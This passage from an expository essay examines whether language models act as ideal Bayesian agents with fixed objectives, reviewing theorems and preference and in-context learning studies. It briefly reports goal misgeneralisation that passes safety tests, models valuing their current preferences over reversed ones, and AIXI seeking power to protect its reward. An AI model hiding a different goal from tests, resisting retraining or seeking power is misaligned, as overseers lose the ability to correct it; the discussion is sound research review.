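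With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and some undominated rules are only limits of Bayesian ones. One such rule is to take a thermometer reading at face value when its errors follow a bell curve and the penalty is the squared error. No prior whose probabilities add up to 1 makes this exactly the best estimate, but the best estimates under flatter and flatter priors get arbitrarily close to it.

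If a system acts like a Bayesian with some prior, this shows little more than that it avoids wasteful choices. It doesn't show that the system represents probabilities or calculates with them.

The theorem rules out more behaviour when it is applied to several decisions together. Suppose one new lever pays with probability 0.8 if it rained last night and 0.2 if it didn't, and another does the reverse. An agent that always chooses the best worst case will reject each of them for a familiar lever that pays with probability 0.45. Each choice fits some prior, but no single prior fits both. The two choices together are also dominated, since pulling both new levers would pay 1.0 on average whatever the weather, while pulling the familiar lever twice pays 0.9. An observer who knows that the agent cares only about payouts, and that the weather hasn't changed, could therefore show that the agent isn't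 an ideal Bayesian agent.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Real agents make mistakes, so their behaviour has even more possible explanations. A system might refuse a bet because it dislikes the bet and chooses well, or because it likes the bet and chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem for an observer who knows a person's whole policy and wants to learn what the person values. The observer has to work out both the person's reward function and their "planner", which turns that reward into behaviour and includes any biases.

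For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward. The observer therefore can't exclude any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent trying to help a person whose goal it can't identify can't avoid a large risk, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

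A natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as the universal prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
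- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

Reversing both parts of any pair also gives the same behaviour and adds only a few bits to the code. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants an outcome and pursues it well from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst means of getting it. These results hold for reference machines on which the basic operations have short code. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the correct pair could have the shortest code on a contrived machine.

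Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people has to include the size of each such bias. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone.

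This is a strong argument against inferring goals from behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the agent being human. Researchers do have more evidence about a machine, since they can inspect its internal workings and may know how its developers trained it. This evidence helps, but they still have to interpret it. For example, if a program stores a number for each option and picks the lowest, someone has to decide whether the numbers measure how bad each option is, so that the program is pursuing its goal, or how good each option is, so that the program is working against its goal.

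An observer who already knows the objective can learn much more. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with a choice between two treatments. Suppose treatment A can work only if the patient has a hidden condition, and B only if the patient doesn't. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition, tells the agent each value, and notes when the agent changes its choice. If an agent that wants to cure the patient switches from B to A at a probability of one third, it must be treating A as twice as effective as B in the cases where each can work. By repeating this method, the experimenter can recover a causal model of everything that affects the objective, if the agent responds nearly optimally to every such change.

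The theorem doesn't show whether the agent stores such a model internally. It also concerns what the agent believes, not how it formed those beliefs, so passing the test wouldn't show that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Levine notes that without further assumptions, it is impossible even in principle to infer both the goal and the model from behaviour.

### What becomes testable

Once an observer makes some assumptions, behaviour can show that a system doesn't update as a Bayesian toward a fixed objective. If its answers are supposed to express one ranking, it shouldn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the order of some observations carries no information, rearranging them shouldn't change its conclusions.

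Calibration is another common test. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is useful to know but is a poor test of updating. If half of all pulls pay, a forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated even though it never learns anything. An agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly but starts with even odds that a lever is good will be badly calibrated at first if 90% of the new levers it meets are good.

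Whether an objective stays fixed is harder to test, because two objectives can agree in every situation tried so far. For example, if a booking program is trained only on routes where the cheapest flight is also the fastest, no test on those routes can show whether it pursues low prices or short journeys. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended during training and safety tests but has learned a different goal, which shows only later. A test in new situations can reveal such a difference, but passing it rules out only the objectives that would have led to different behaviour there.

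### Do language models have one ranking?

The largest claims about coherent preferences in language models come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models choices between pairs from a list of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to reply with "A" or "B". The researchers presented the options in both orders, combined the answers, and looked for utilities that would explain them. Since the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that a model picks x over y is

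Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce. In larger models, the utility fitted to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

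These results show a pattern in models' answers that random replies wouldn't produce, which makes it harder to dismiss the answers as unconnected. But they don't show that a model always chooses its best option, as an ideal agent would, or that it would act to save the painting it says should be saved.

The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. If a model always answers "A", combining the two orders makes it look indifferent between the outcomes. This is a sensible way to look for a ranking despite such a habit, but it can't show that individual answers follow the ranking. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures the habit itself. It tests 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards, swapping the order of the options and changing their labels from a and b to x and y. If a model's choice flips under such a change, the paper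 concludes that the model is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' own findings counts against a fixed objective. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts after delays of up to 60 months, and found that a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers closely. An exponential curve, which cuts value by the same proportion every month, fitted poorly. Hyperbolic discounting leads an agent to change its mind as payments get closer. If a dollar in t months is worth 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1t) dollars now, the agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which is worth about $958. When both payments are two years further away, it prefers the $1,150, which is worth about $319, to the $1,000, which is worth about $294. It therefore plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the time comes. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise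 that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. They measured delays only from the present, so a reversal in GPT-4o's choices is inferred from the curve and was not observed.

Newer studies disagree about whether a single ranking is enough. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The choices also passed checks for cycles. But a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks highest, which the paper's subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

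*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds preference cycles that no single ranking can explain. It proposes that a model mixes several coherent rankings, and reports that such mixtures often predict held-out choices better. Rankings that are each consistent can produce a cycle when mixed. For example, if a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three.

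The two findings can both be right, because a single ranking can predict most choices well, especially between outcomes of very different value, while a mixture does better on the rest. But unlike an ideal agent, a system that draws one of several rankings each time it chooses doesn't have one fixed objective, even if 94% of its choices are consistent with one.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate what a described person would want, for instance how much the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. If a self-consistent model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay about $50 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates showed large and persistent departures from any single utility function. This shows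 that the models don't reason about the person as an ideal Bayesian agent would with one settled account of the person's wishes. Because the estimates concern someone else's preferences, they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models favour keeping their current values. Larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their stronger preferences had reversed. Most agents with a fixed objective would do the same, since a future self with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. But the researchers could retrain a model to adopt the preferences of a citizen assembly, so a model's objective is fixed at most until someone changes its weights. They found no sign in these results that current models actively resist such changes.

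### Imagined evidence should not teach anything

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested updating instead of preferences. They studied how models learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, and checked whether the predictions satisfy the martingale property. If the order of observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's probability for the next observation must equal its probability for any later one, given the same data. Filling in the observations in between from its own predictions adds no new information, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average.

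For example, after the new lever pays out once, the agent gives the next pull a 68% chance of paying. If it imagines that pull paying, its prediction for the one after rises to about 76.5%, and if it imagines a failure, the prediction falls to 50%. The weighted average, 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, is again 0.68.

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sequences of random zeros and ones, or numbers drawn from a bell curve, and compared how they continued the sequences with the output of an exact Bayesian program. After 50 zeros and ones, most models passed when tested on their next 25 predictions, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent over 100 predictions. With bell-curve numbers, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients with symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues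 concluded that this kind of learning isn't Bayesian.

The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than they look. Falck and colleagues explain that a model may follow Bayes' rule nearly always and occasionally slip, so they relied mainly on short sequences. A model with a 1% chance of slipping at each step has a 22% chance of at least one slip in 25 predictions and a 63% chance in 100. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the test can be applied to any model that gives probabilities.

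Falck and colleagues' conclusion is also limited, because they tested whether models act as though the order of the data doesn't matter, which is a stricter requirement than following Bayes' rule. Any program that gives a probability for each next symbol also gives a probability to every whole sequence, and its later predictions are exactly what Bayes' rule would derive from those sequence probabilities. For example, if it gives a first payout a probability of 0.5 and a second one 0.6 after that, it gives the pair 0.3, and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 is 0.6. In this trivial sense no such program can violate Bayes' rule. Solomonoff's predictor would sometimes fail the order test, because it considers patterns in the order. It expects a 0 after 01010101 but not after 00001111. A failure is therefore evidence that a model isn't a Bayesian who knows the order is irrelevant, but it doesn't rule out every kind of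 ideal Bayesian agent.

Passing the test would also prove little, because a predictor that always answers 50% has the martingale property. The test covers only prediction, so it cannot show whether a model has an objective.

### Teaching a model to act like a Bayesian

Researchers can also train a model to imitate Bayesian decisions and then look inside it. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this training, which they call Bayesian teaching. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) describe the task and examine the resulting models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*.

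In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 kinds of user. An ordinary program can therefore apply Bayes' rule exactly and recommend the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on this program's recommendations and another on the users' true choices.

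Although the program is sometimes wrong about the user, training on its guesses produced more Bayesian behaviour than training on the user's true choices. In the main experiments, with the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the copy trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time. The copy trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model agreed about one time in three, close to the rate expected from guessing. Perfect training on true choices would in theory also produce Bayesian predictions, but real training can fall well short of that. Some of the gap may also arise because the flight with the highest expected value isn't always the one most likely to be the user's favourite.

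The first copy's mistakes resembled those of an uncertain Bayesian. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. The other copy gave them 48% and 26%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy.

Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that behaviour alone can't show whether a model has the right beliefs or reaches the right answer by another route. They trained simple decoders to read the model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. They then replaced part of that activity with a pattern representing a particular belief, such as that the user strongly dislikes high prices, and checked whether the model's recommendation changed to fit.

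| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian program | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | 84% | 69% |
| Distance of decoded beliefs from the program's before the last round (lower is closer) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to an inserted belief (chance is about 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement when an exact calculation uses the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The third row is the most informative because it tests what causes the recommendations. Both copies contain readable information about the user, but only the first clearly uses it. Inserting a random pattern of the same size hardly changed the recommendations, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the effect. Even in the first copy, the researchers could still read the belief in the upper layers, where inserting a different one no longer had any effect, so a decoder can find information that the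 model doesn't act on.

The last row helps show whether the errors come from a copy's beliefs or from how it uses them. An exact calculation using the first copy's decoded beliefs did only two percentage points better than the copy itself, so the copy already makes nearly the best use of the beliefs it has. The second copy would gain nine points from the same calculation. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training makes a model about as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

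This is much better evidence than behaviour alone, but it supports a narrow claim. The range of possible users was small, and the objective belonged to the user. The experiment shows that training can produce something close to Bayesian belief and choice within one task, but not that a general model updates this way about everything else or has a lasting objective of its own.

### A hypothesis about machines or a standard for them

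People use the ideal Bayesian agent in two ways, and evidence bears on them differently. Some treat it as a hypothesis about what capable machines are like, or will become. Levine gives two reasons to expect such machines to resemble it. Competition may eliminate agents whose inconsistent preferences others can exploit, and reinforcement learning trains agents with an explicit numerical reward. He adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, particularly when conditions differ from those in training.

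The hypothesis that a system updates as a Bayesian toward a fixed objective has to be open to refutation. A defender can explain away any single failure by proposing a different prior or a stranger objective, but each change makes the hypothesis less useful for predicting what the system will do next. When the prior and objective are stated in advance, experiments on language models count against an exact match but support a rough one in some settings, most clearly where researchers trained the models for it.

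Others treat the ideal as a standard. Tsvilodub and colleagues, for example, calculate what an exact Bayesian would recommend and measure how far each model falls short. If a model gets 16% of the recommendations wrong, the errors show a shortcoming in the model and don't refute Bayes' rule. Engineers can also adopt the standard as a design goal, in whole or in part. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probabilities of different explanations without pursuing goals in the world. Their design keeps the ideal agent's way of handling beliefs but deliberately leaves out its objective. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training problem.

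The Bayesian standard can still be the wrong one. Dominitz and Manski see no uniquely best way to choose among undominated actions. On this view, a system that guards against the worst case in a single decision departs from the Bayesian standard, but not everyone would call that a mistake. Anyone who does has to defend the prior as well as Bayes' rule.

The Legg-Hutter definition ranks agents only by their results, so AIXI would stay at the top of that ranking even if language models turned out not to be Bayesian. But the argument that AIXI would seek power to protect its reward applies to a real system only to the extent that the system plans toward a lasting objective, and a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes is not enough to show that it does.
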